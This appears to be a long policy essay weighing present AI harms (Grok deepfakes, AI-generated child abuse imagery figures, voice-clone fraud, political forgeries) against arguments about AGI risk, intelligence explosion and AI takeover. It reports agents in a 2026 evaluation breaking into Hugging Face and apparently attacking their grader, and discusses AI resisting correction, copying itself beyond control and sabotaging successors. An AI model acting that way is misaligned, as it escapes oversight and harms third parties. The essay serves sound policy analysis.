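Governments reacted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia announced they would block Grok. In Britain, the communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January, demanded an explanation by 9 January, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. According to *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026), the regulator is examining whether X assessed the risks before it changed its service, took appropriate steps to keep illegal images away from British users, and removed them quickly once it knew of them. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases a court can order internet providers to block the site. Musk accused the British authorities of looking for an excuse for censorship.

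The decisions have come much more slowly. According to Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026), Ofcom soon confirmed that X had introduced measures against intimate images of real people, but kept the case open to establish what had gone wrong. The case had reached its decision phase by 14 October, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), which also mentions a Reuters finding that Grok could still produce such images. The European Commission's investigation of X was still undecided at the start of December, when an EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new rule when it had not enforced the old one. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. X had filed three of these assessments without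 covering Grok in any of them, and in one it rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

Improving one chatbot would not end the problem, even on X. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh describes posts on the site that invite users to see a neighbour or "a girl you know" without clothes, and complains that X blocked his organisation's attempt to study them.

### Child sexual abuse material

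An offender can use an image model to produce new child abuse imagery without access to a child. Real people are still harmed, because some of the imagery shows recognisable children and some models were trained on photographs of real abuse, which victimises the survivors again. The main source of figures is the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose analysts find such material online and work to have it removed. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that the charity's analysts assessed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025. Girls made up 97 per cent of the children in the illegal images. The Foundation adds that a single application can now do what used to require several tools and some technical expertise.

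Whether this is a steep rise depends on what is counted. *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* (Jacques, 2026) gives a 14 per cent increase in images and videos combined. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) covers the same year but counts reports, each of which may contain one image or many.

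| What the Foundation counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and videos together | about 7,040 (implied) | 8,029 | up 14% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | about 265 times as many |
| Still images, by subtraction | about 7,030 | 4,586 | down about 35% |
| Reports with realistic AI material | 193 | 491 | up 154% |

The number of still images therefore seems to have fallen by about a third in a year when headlines reported record levels. But in the first half of 2026 analysts assessed 6,310 still images, 40 per cent more than in the whole of 2025 and nearly three times that year's monthly rate, according to the Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). Swings this large suggest that a few big finds can move the total, and that the numbers partly reflect where analysts looked.

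Detection can distort the trend in either direction. More searching finds more material, so the count can grow even when the supply does not. But the Foundation's analysts often recognise an image as synthetic only because they already know the real victim it depicts, so they may record a good fake of an unknown child as a photograph. Better searching alone is unlikely to explain the rise in AI videos from 13 to 3,443 in a year, and realistic AI video had only just become possible. Jacques reports that 65 per cent of the AI videos fell into the most serious category in British law, against 43 per cent of videos made without AI.

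AI material still accounts for a small share of the Foundation's confirmed reports. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) gives the year's total as 312,030, so the 491 reports with realistic AI material are about one in 640. The Foundation also says synthetic material increases the risk that viewers will go on to abuse children. That may well be true, but we cannot test a causal claim by counting images.

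In the first half of 2026, a British service that helps under-18s block intimate images of themselves received 420 reports of pictures the children believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that some of these may not have involved AI, since ordinary editing software can also produce fakes. The figure also depends on how many children know about the service. Its advantage over the other counts is that every report comes from a child who says the picture is of them.

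### Fraud with borrowed voices and faces

Voice cloning lets a swindler sound like the boss or grandson he claims to be. The frauds collected by Li and colleagues include a 2019 case in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice, a Hong Kong syndicate that applied for loans with faked faces, and an advertisement that used the likeness of the television doctor Michael Mosley after his death. The 2019 case is especially good evidence that this kind of harm doesn't require general intelligence, because it happened before the release of GPT-3, when no general assistant of the modern kind existed.

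Scams that use faked endorsements rely on large numbers of advertisements. In a typical scheme, a video shows a celebrity explaining how an investment made them rich, and clicking on it leads to a site that collects card details. In 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta had underestimated the risk of such advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users* reports the Commission's view that Meta had acknowledged scam advertisements in four annual risk reports without changing its approach, and had not assessed the tactics that scammers reuse at scale, including AI-made celebrities. Meta rejects the findings and says that since last year it has removed more than 159 million scam advertisements, 92 per cent of them before anyone complained, and 16 million accounts linked to criminal scam centres.

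The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, estimates that Europeans lose more than €4 billion a year to online financial scams, with or without AI. The share that involved synthetic media is unknown, and the share that would not have happened without it is smaller still, because swindlers were putting stolen photographs of celebrities beside false quotations long before they could fake videos of them talking. Meta's numbers have the same limitation, and they come from the company under investigation. The evidence that criminals use these tools is solid, but the €4 billion figure does not measure how much the tools have added to the losses.

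Unlike sexual imagery, fraud fails if the victim spots the fake. Li and colleagues therefore expect software that detects synthetic media, and records of where a file came from, to reduce fraud and extortion. These measures work best where a platform can check a video before showing it, and help less when someone answers the phone and hears what sounds like a frightened relative.

### Politics, and the doubt cast on real recordings

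Image and voice models have also made political forgery easy. The 499 incidents include fabricated photographs of Donald Trump with black voters and a fake address by Vladimir Putin that Russian radio stations broadcast in 2023. That year, an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon caused a brief dip in the American stock market. Little stopped Grok users from making more political fakes. AI Forensics found over 350 public figures in the Grok images it examined, about a third of them political, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026).

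Evidence that such forgeries have changed an election is much weaker than the evidence of abuse or fraud. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists who looked at 78 election deepfakes, concluded that fears of AI misinformation had been overblown. They argue that the hard part of misinformation is distributing it, since lies have always been easy to make. The Putin broadcast fits their argument, since the Kremlin said the fake reached listeners through hacked radio stations. The coding of the 499 incidents cannot disprove that argument. It records society as the victim in nearly every political case, but it uses the worst case where the outcome is unclear, so a forged photograph that nobody believed could be recorded as harm to a whole country.

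Li and colleagues accept part of this criticism and take a middle position, that AI changes misinformation in small steps. This position is hard to refute, because if a forgery moved a few thousand votes, its effect would be almost impossible to detect among everything else that moves votes. The Pentagon picture is better evidence, since share prices respond within minutes and leave a record. Experiments on whether chatbots can change people's minds in conversation test something else, as they involve no forgery. For now, abuse and fraud are stronger evidence of present harm than elections are.

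Synthetic media can also do harm by casting doubt on genuine recordings. Once people know that video can be faked, a person caught on camera can claim that the footage is fake. Researchers call this benefit to the guilty the "liar's dividend". The Internet Watch Foundation describes a version in criminal cases, the "deepfake defence", in which an offender claims that real evidence of child abuse came from an AI model and that no such child exists. The existence of these models makes the denial plausible even if the offender has never used one. The same doubt can hurt innocent people when others accuse them of passing off AI output as their own work. Li and colleagues classed only seven of their 499 incidents as disputes over whether anyone had used AI, but that count is little guide to how often false denials succeed, because a database won't record a denial as false if everyone believes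 it.

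## The case against building AI policy around AGI

Evidence of abuse and fraud gives governments a reason to act on synthetic media, but not a reason to ignore AGI. Critics who want to keep AGI from guiding policy need further arguments, and they make at least four: that the term is too vague and serves the people who sell it, that the goal comes from an ideology and favours systems too broad to test, that AGI is a poor goal for research, and that reaching it would have no sudden effects. The same few critics often make several of these arguments, so people tend to accept or reject them together. But the arguments are independent, and none relies on the complaint that talk of AGI distracts from present harm.

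### A vague term that suits its sellers

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call AGI a "vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. They cite how prominent people use the term as evidence. Mark Zuckerberg has said he has no one-sentence definition of AGI. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, used to lead chants of "Feel the AGI!" around the office. The most precise definition they cite, from OpenAI and Microsoft, depends only on reaching $100 billion in profit. They argue that definitions mostly suit the financial interests of whoever writes them, and that "AGI" now inspires the awe that "AI" did before marketers overused the term.

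Hanna and Bender also describe what people use the term "AGI" to justify. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has said we needn't worry about the carbon emissions of AI systems because AGI will solve climate change. They think promises of AGI also helped motivate Stargate, an infrastructure project announced beside Donald Trump in January 2025, and a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed that year.

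A promise that can't be tested benefits the seller, because nobody can show that it has been broken. Hanna and Bender's essay is less convincing about particular policies. Companies would want to avoid fifty sets of state rules even if nobody had mentioned AGI. The essay also cites the California governor's hope of using AI to reduce traffic and homelessness, which has little to do with AGI. Hanna and Bender also describe chatbots as programs that are good at one thing, predicting words. That is roughly how developers train the core of a chatbot, but it is a poor guide to what an agent can do once it operates a computer.

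In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared work on AGI to driving toward a region whose borders blur only once you are near. A driver going from Hamburg to the Alps knows in Hanover which way to go and that she hasn't arrived, even though nobody could tell her exactly where the Alps begin. That question only matters in the foothills. On this view, the word AGI can be meaningful without an exact boundary, and arguments over whether the latest model qualifies may be a sign that AGI is close.

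The comparison has two weaknesses. People can misjudge how far they are from the goal, as the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference did when they hoped that ten men could make significant progress in two months. The comparison also assumes that everyone has the same goal, but a company pursuing $100 billion in profits and a researcher pursuing Chollet's learning efficiency may have different ones.

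Even if Irving's comparison is right, it is more useful for planning than for law. A driver can pack snow chains without knowing where the mountains begin, and a government can fund safety research without knowing where AGI begins. But a law that applies to AGI needs a clear threshold, and if Irving is right, that threshold is hardest to identify when the law is about to take effect. Legislators can instead base the law on something measurable, such as training computation or a specific dangerous ability, but then the statute does not need to mention AGI.

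### An ideology, and systems too broad to test

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres ask why people want to build AGI. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Some of these hope to improve or transcend human beings through technology, while others are more concerned with reasoning well or doing the most good. They trace the values behind much of the work on AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and class prejudice survive among people building AGI, whose systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They also argue that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps these people avoid accountability.

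The history may be accurate, but people's motives for making a claim don't show that it is false. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation, were committed eugenicists, and correlation is still a sound method. Whether a model could help someone attack a power grid has to be tested, and the result doesn't depend on the tester's philosophy. The ideology may not be needed to explain the harm either, since a developer who cared only about profit might build much the same system. Hanna and Bender explain the harm largely by money, and "Stochastic Parrots", which Gebru co-wrote, traced prejudice in language models to their training text.

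Motives matter when outsiders have to take someone's word. If a company keeps its test results private and asks the public to trust that it is working for humanity, its leaders' beliefs about humanity are relevant evidence.

The same paper contains an engineering argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives, summarised in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025). Engineers test a product under "standard operating conditions", which is hard to do if the seller advertises a "universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment". An inspector can check that a lift safely carries its maximum load, but a general assistant has no equivalent limit, and each new kind of input, such as images or sound, adds more untested situations. Evaluators can still test for particular dangers, such as help with a cyberattack, but passing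 those tests gives little evidence about dangers they haven't thought of.

Gebru and Torres want researchers to work on defined tasks instead of AGI, so that they can develop safety protocols for those tasks. That would make accidents easier to find and prevent, but it would do much less about misuse. VALL-E, for example, has a very well-defined task, which is to clone voices. A similar product could pass every test of that task and still work well for telephone fraud.

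### A poor goal for research

"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research," by Blili-Hamelin and 15 co-authors, including Margaret Mitchell, mainly addresses researchers, not legislators. A north-star goal is a single distant aim that guides a whole field. The paper describes six "traps" that already make it hard for AI researchers to choose good goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes each of them worse.

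The paper lists vagueness as one of the traps because it leads to weak science. Unless researchers define what counts as general intelligence, no experiment can show that a system lacks it. The paper cites a study that treated a model's ability to link objects to their visual context as evidence of "imagination", without establishing that this ability was the same as human imagination. Researchers may also explore a system without a firm hypothesis, find something interesting, and then present it as though they had set out to test it.

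Another trap is the "goal lottery", in which luck and money can decide which goals a field adopts. Nearly all leading AI systems are now based on neural networks, but researchers neglected these for decades while industry invested in expert systems (programs that apply rules written from expert knowledge). Interest in neural networks revived partly because graphics chips happened to suit them. A field that puts most of its computing power into one idea of AGI could be making a similar mistake.

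The trap most relevant to multimodal models is "generality debt", in which researchers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The paper lists eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, including the number of tasks a system can do, its performance on unfamiliar data, and the variety of data it can take in or produce. A model can handle more kinds of data without becoming more general in the other senses. For instance, it could learn to read X-rays without getting better at planning.

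Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them. They prefer this to keeping AGI as a goal and defining it better, because they think a single unifying goal conflicts with pluralism and "AGI" now has such strong cultural associations that even a careful definition won't prevent hype. But they admit they can't rule out that a better definition would work, and they think "Levels of AGI" already avoids some of the traps.

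The paper's criticism of research practice is well supported, but most of its evidence concerns machine learning in general. It doesn't measure how much talk of AGI worsens these problems, and researchers were pursuing benchmark scores long before the term became fashionable. If the field insists on one overall goal, the paper suggests "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is no more specific than AGI.

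The larger problem for policy is that companies are pursuing AGI whether or not it is a good goal. A government that thinks a technology is a bad idea has more reason to make policy about it. The argument that AGI is a bad goal is therefore relevant to how governments spend research money, but it gives no reason to leave AGI out of safety planning.

### Not a milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who looked at the 78 election deepfakes, make the most developed of the four arguments. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they claim that a company's announcement that it had built AGI, by whatever definition, would have no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Everyone could see when the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the bomb had an immediate effect on the war. They expect AGI to have neither a clear moment of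 success nor an immediate effect.

They argue that a new ability has little economic effect until people build products around it, train staff, reorganise firms and change laws. Electricity, computing and the internet took decades to spread. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged below 3 per cent. They say OpenAI's work-based definition of AGI therefore describes the state of the world and not a property of an AI system. No laboratory test could show that an AI system outperforms medical researchers, for example, because that depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people.

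They distinguish capability, which is how well a system solves set tasks, from power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. Proving a theorem is a capability, but a system can order materials and direct experiments only if somebody gives it the power to do so. Their longer essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, therefore concentrates on limiting power. Operators can give a system only the access it needs, monitor it, make its actions reversible, and install "circuit breakers" that stop it when it crosses a safety limit.

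They also want the main defences against misuse to lie outside the model. A model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a thief's, so email filters and secure browsers can do more than a refusal. They prefer regulators to focus on how people use AI, with some exceptions such as transparency rules for developers. They call AI "normal" but still consider it important, and in an interview with Persuasion Narayanan compared its likely effects to those of electricity.

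Catastrophic misalignment occurs when an advanced AI system acts against its developer's or user's intentions, with disastrous results. Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the question. But an asteroid with those odds is well worth tracking, and other risks that are speculative in this sense can also deserve a great deal of attention.

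The Grok episode suggests that adoption isn't always slow, since the harm spread within days and no firm had to retrain its staff. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), also by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues more generally that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. It replies to Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), which largely accepts their economic argument but not their view of the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that their case on misuse rests on the balance between attackers and defenders, not on slow adoption.

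They think governments can shift that balance through resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. This would include helping hospitals and schools find flaws in their own software, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous models out of most people's hands. They say nonproliferation works for at most a few months, until models that anyone can download catch up.

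This is a strong argument against relying on restrictions alone. But resilience requires sustained funding and coordination, which the essay admits the American government is bad at. If hospitals are slow to fix their systems, restrictions that give them a few more months could help them a good deal. The argument also doesn't count against laws on present harms. A legal review in Jotwell notes that it doesn't extend to measures on deepfakes or misinformation.

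*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, disputes that gradual effects show AI to be continuous with past technologies. Effects may be gradual at first and then stop being so. This would most plausibly happen inside the companies that build AI, which can use a powerful model on their own code and experiments before releasing it, without waiting for customers or other firms to reorganise. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, writes that people may soon build a system able to develop its own successor, starting recursive self-improvement. Clark's wording is cautious, and he co-founded Anthropic, which has an interest in people believing this.

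A developer may first use a new AI system in its own research, where mistakes could affect every later model. This is a problem for the claim in *AI as Normal Technology* that a system must prove reliable in less critical settings before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions. Market pressure is also weaker for internal use, because no customer sees the failures.

Harm can begin even during testing. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Rules that apply only to released products would not cover such cases, and outsiders may never hear of them. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that even the European duty to report serious incidents has important limits.

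Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the break-in was a failure of the controls they recommend, such as restricted access and monitoring, and that better defences at the target might have stopped it. But developers would then need to apply those controls before release, and regulators would need to count internal use as use.

Narayanan and Kapoor have never ruled out a sudden change. In 2025 they wrote that they might be wrong about recursive self-improvement, and called for early-warning systems to detect it. They added that definitions of AGI don't capture it, since a system might be AGI but far from improving itself, or able to improve itself without being AGI. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says their framework holds unless or until such a sudden change happens, and explains why he isn't very worried about one. An August essay that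 Narayanan and Kapoor list in *At a glance* reports that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. The evidence comes from two case studies of mid-2026 agents and doesn't cover later agents that developers may build with their help.

### If AGI is near

If a system matched people across most cognitive tasks within a few years, it would be hard to maintain that AGI refers to nothing in particular. But there would still be a case against using the term in law. A company may now attract investors by announcing AGI. If a statute attached expensive duties to the label, the same company would have a strong incentive to deny that its system qualified, and with so many definitions available, it could probably find one that its system didn't meet.

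If AGI were built, the engineering argument would become stronger, because evaluators would have more to test and any failure could do more damage. Knowing that the goal of AGI has roots in eugenics would not help evaluators predict what the system might do. It would be too late to prevent the system by criticizing AGI as a research goal, though people could still reasonably object that a few companies had chosen that goal for everyone.

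The claim that AGI is not a milestone depends more than the other three arguments on what happens inside AI developers. Hospitals and courts might take decades to adopt a new system, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, because they would still need to satisfy regulators and change how they work. But if the system greatly accelerated its developer's own research, what that developer could do might change suddenly despite slow adoption elsewhere. Early warning would therefore require tracking how much of the research AI was doing and how much it was speeding up the work. Regulators could require developers to report those figures without deciding whether the system was AGI.

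## The case that AGI is a separate and larger danger

People who fear AGI more than present misuse argue that some AI systems could do irreversible damage, so society couldn't make them safe in the usual way, by learning from accidents. They seldom call fraud and abuse minor. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) make this case in a Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. For most risks, they want developers to release a technology in stages, watch for harm and then correct it, a method they call "observe and mitigate", and they warn that premature precautions can backfire. They make an exception for severe harm, meaning an incident "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". Their precedent is the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by theoretical analysis.

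This definition of "severe" excludes any harm that happens regularly, including telephone fraud and deepfake abuse, however many people they hurt. Shah and colleagues add that other risks matter too, so the definition classifies harms by how society can deal with them and does not rank the victims.

### The four premises

The people who make this argument word it differently, but it comes down to four premises:

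1. AI systems that can do most cognitive work could act on their own and in very large numbers.
2. Their goals may not match ours.
3. Some of the resulting errors would be irreversible.
4. Safeguards take years to build.

If all four are true, people have to build the safeguards before they build the systems.

A developer can run many copies of one model, so the number of AI workers could be large. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, pictures a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Quartz describes as millions of systems working at machine speed and coordinating flawlessly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes a rough estimate. OpenAI alone can generate about $10^{13}$ tokens a day, and on one set of AI research tasks models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human researcher's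 working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a workforce of 20 million. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's. But even 2 million is far more than the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the usual argument that an AI system's goals could make it dangerous. Developers may give a system a goal with consequences they didn't foresee, as King Midas did when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that he couldn't eat. Almost any goal also gives a system reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and keep that goal unchanged, since it is less likely to succeed otherwise. Because of this tendency, which philosophers call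 instrumental convergence, a system might resist correction without any malice.

This reasoning works best for a system that pursues one goal consistently over a long time, and it isn't obvious that a model trained on text and human feedback will do so. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a philosophy paper on AGI, explicitly assumes that AGI pursues goals "in some sense". Shah and colleagues assume less. They count a system as misaligned whenever it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and they define "knowingly" broadly enough to include an instinctive bias left over from training.

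Solving that problem might create another, because an AGI that faithfully served its users would also serve those with terrible aims. *Misalignment or misuse?* concludes that some influential alignment techniques plausibly make misuse easier, and suggests that current systems may involve a milder form of this trade-off.

In this argument, an error is irreversible if people lose the ability to correct it. A faked nude of a schoolgirl can circulate for the rest of her life, and no law will remove every copy. But society can still restrict the tool, as X eventually did with Grok, and prosecute the people who used it. People might lose that ability if AI systems ran on computers outside their operators' control and resisted attempts to remove them. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely, now sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic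 and irreversible loss of control", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Chan and colleagues describe another way people could lose it, in which AI systems obey perfectly and a government or company uses them to escape every check on its power.

Chan and colleagues explain the need for lead time by comparing viruses with vaccines. AI might speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to patients one by one. They expect a smaller gap in computer security, where AI can work on the defence as fast as on the attack. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a tree who is wise but very slow.

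Safeguards designed before anyone has seen the dangerous system may prove useless or counterproductive, a problem Shah and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. As a compromise, they work now on risks that could plausibly arise from current methods and leave others, including those specific to superintelligence, until there is more evidence.

The argument matters even if its premises are uncertain. Someone who gave each of the first three a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would put the chance of all three at one in eight. The danger would then be unlikely, but a government would still have good reason to prepare for it.

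### What a voice cloner lacks

A voice cloner does not make plans, and a fraudster has to start each call, so the damage can grow only with the number of fraudsters and the hours they work. A better cloner also does not help anyone build the next one. Much the same is true of an image generator, although millions of people may use it at once, as they did with Grok.

An agent that chose its own victims and phoned them unattended would remove the limit on hours. It would have some of the autonomy in the argument, but the police could still seize the computers it ran on, and it wouldn't be improving itself. Shah and colleagues say that agents bring new risks because their tools let them do more. For example, a misaligned system that can use a network could more easily copy itself out of its developer's control.

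Breadth adds to the danger because a long plan usually calls for several kinds of skill. An agent that writes excellent software but can't read a screen or understand an email will sooner or later need a person's help. This is one reason multimodality contributes to the risk, though it is harmless enough in itself. Breadth alone isn't dangerous either. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

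### AI that speeds up AI research

Skill at AI research is the feature that could have the largest effect, because it could shorten the time available for everything else. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, wrote a paper about this possibility. Stan (2026) reported on it in *The window for action may close* on 28 September 2026. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less. AI systems would do more and more of the research, producing better AI systems that would do it faster still.

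New ideas also get harder to find, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation. If AI does all the research, so that the effective workforce grows in proportion to software quality $A$, then

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

where $c$ is a constant, $\lambda$ measures how much extra research labour adds to progress, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ decides the result. Above 1, progress accelerates, and below 1 it fades.

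An earlier study estimated $r$ at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Averaging across them gives $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months, so what now takes a year would take five weeks.

These figures are uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90 per cent interval for $r$ extends well below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38. The historical data also come from years in which computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from this growth. By the ninth doubling, software quality would double in about two weeks, but a large training run can now take three months or more. Developers could perhaps keep improving a model after its main training, but Chan and colleagues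 say it is unclear how much improvement that would allow. The equation implies infinitely many doublings within about 19 months, so it must fail at some point, and nobody knows whether that would happen before or after the tenfold speed-up.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and also list shortages of data and tasks that resist automation. They say the productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the level an explosion would need, though newer systems are probably approaching it. Their evidence makes an explosion plausible but doesn't show that it is likely. Even a much smaller acceleration would leave less time to build safeguards, while people were handing over to AI the research in which they might have noticed a fault. A misaligned system could also sabotage the training of its successor.

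### The warnings, and the agents of 2026

In November 2026 Christiano spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, which Field (2026) covered for Forbes Australia in *'Sock puppets'*. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026), he said the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly even if laboratories built as fast as they could and nobody intervened. Hinton found it terrifying that Christiano thought this could happen within 18 months, and planned to tell a group of government leaders.

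In September Christiano had put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 15 per cent over three years. In December 2024 Hinton gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years. These estimates cover different events and periods, and the coin-toss estimate applies only if nobody intervenes, so together they don't show a rising trend. They are also personal judgements, which are hard for others to check.

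Bengio told AFP in September that humanity was "losing control" of AI. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that he considers autonomous agents the central threat and wants guardrails like those for nuclear arms. Pachocki wrote the same month that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

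The warnings became more urgent after developers' agents reached outside systems without authorisation in 2026. The best-known case is the break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives this case and AI's growing role in building AI as his two reasons for wanting to slow down. He says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at his own company. He accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but infers that equally misaligned agents with greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), perhaps doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

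Narayanan and Kapoor could also read the same facts more mildly, as a failure of controls that the company can improve. The incident supports the claims that agents can act in large numbers and against their developer's wishes. It also suggests that they can do so without ambitious goals, since these agents tried to break into the software that was grading them. But it is poor evidence that such harm would be irreversible, because people found out and the damage was small. Amodei's forecast is at least specific enough to check by September 2027.

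Some critics doubt the motives behind such warnings. In June, after Anthropic suggested a temporary slowdown, Gary Marcus called the idea "cost-free" rhetoric ahead of the company's stock market listing, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. There is reason to suspect Amodei's motives, but much less reason to suspect those of Bengio, who works at a university. Bengio still has some stake in the debate, since Canada and Germany have given CAN$300 million to LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI.

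### Is the danger only human frailty?

Swoboda and colleagues examine objections that appear mostly in the press, where critics rarely explain them fully. They also discuss the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harm. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, so it helps that the paper states every premise.

According to the human-frailty objection, AI can threaten humanity only in combination with familiar human failings, such as careless design, complacent use and self-interested regulation. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the threat, and we have good reasons to reduce them anyway. On this view, there is therefore little need to spend much on scenarios about AGI or an AI takeover.

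Swoboda and colleagues reply that researchers working separately might each behave sensibly and still collectively produce something dangerous. A defender of the objection could call their lack of coordination another human failing, but a term that broad would cover every technological accident, making the claim true but useless. A useful version would have to specify which failings matter, and finding out may require studying the takeover scenarios that the defender wants to ignore. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that people can overcome their failings well enough, particularly if they get only one chance.

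The Hugging Face break-in illustrates the reply. It is fair to blame OpenAI's controls, but fixing them properly requires learning how large groups of agents behave when they pursue a score, and people would not learn that from a general campaign against carelessness.

The objection is partly right about the remedies. Shah and colleagues would back up good training with measures from ordinary computer security. They would treat the model like an untrusted employee, limiting what it can access, logging what it does and watching for anything unusual. People who think AGI is a fantasy could support most of these measures.

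### Would there be time to intervene?

Another objection is that humanity could stop at any of several points before disaster. Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Others have noted that an AI system would depend on people for electricity and chips until machines ran the whole economy, and that it could not use weapons unless someone gave it access. In 2016 Eric Schmidt suggested that people would notice if an AI were trying to exterminate them, and would switch it off.

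Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints would fail because a superintelligence could make money on the markets, persuade people to help it, break into weapons systems and store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to switch it off. This follows rather easily from their definition of a superintelligence as far better than people at nearly everything, including persuasion. We can infer little from it about the weaker systems that would probably come first, which might be able to do great harm and still be easy to switch off.

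Shah and colleagues give a reason to expect such systems. They assume approximate continuity, which means that AI's general abilities don't jump suddenly by a large amount if computing power and research effort grow gradually. If so, there should be warnings. But they deliberately set no limit on how quickly one advance could follow another in calendar time. In the tenfold scenario, governments that would once have had a year to respond to a warning would have about five weeks, and hardly any legislature can pass a considered law in that time.

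The remaining checkpoint is the decision not to build the system. Swoboda and colleagues argue that developers may not recognise a dangerous system in advance, since new abilities can be hard to predict, and that competition discourages them from stopping. No laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023.

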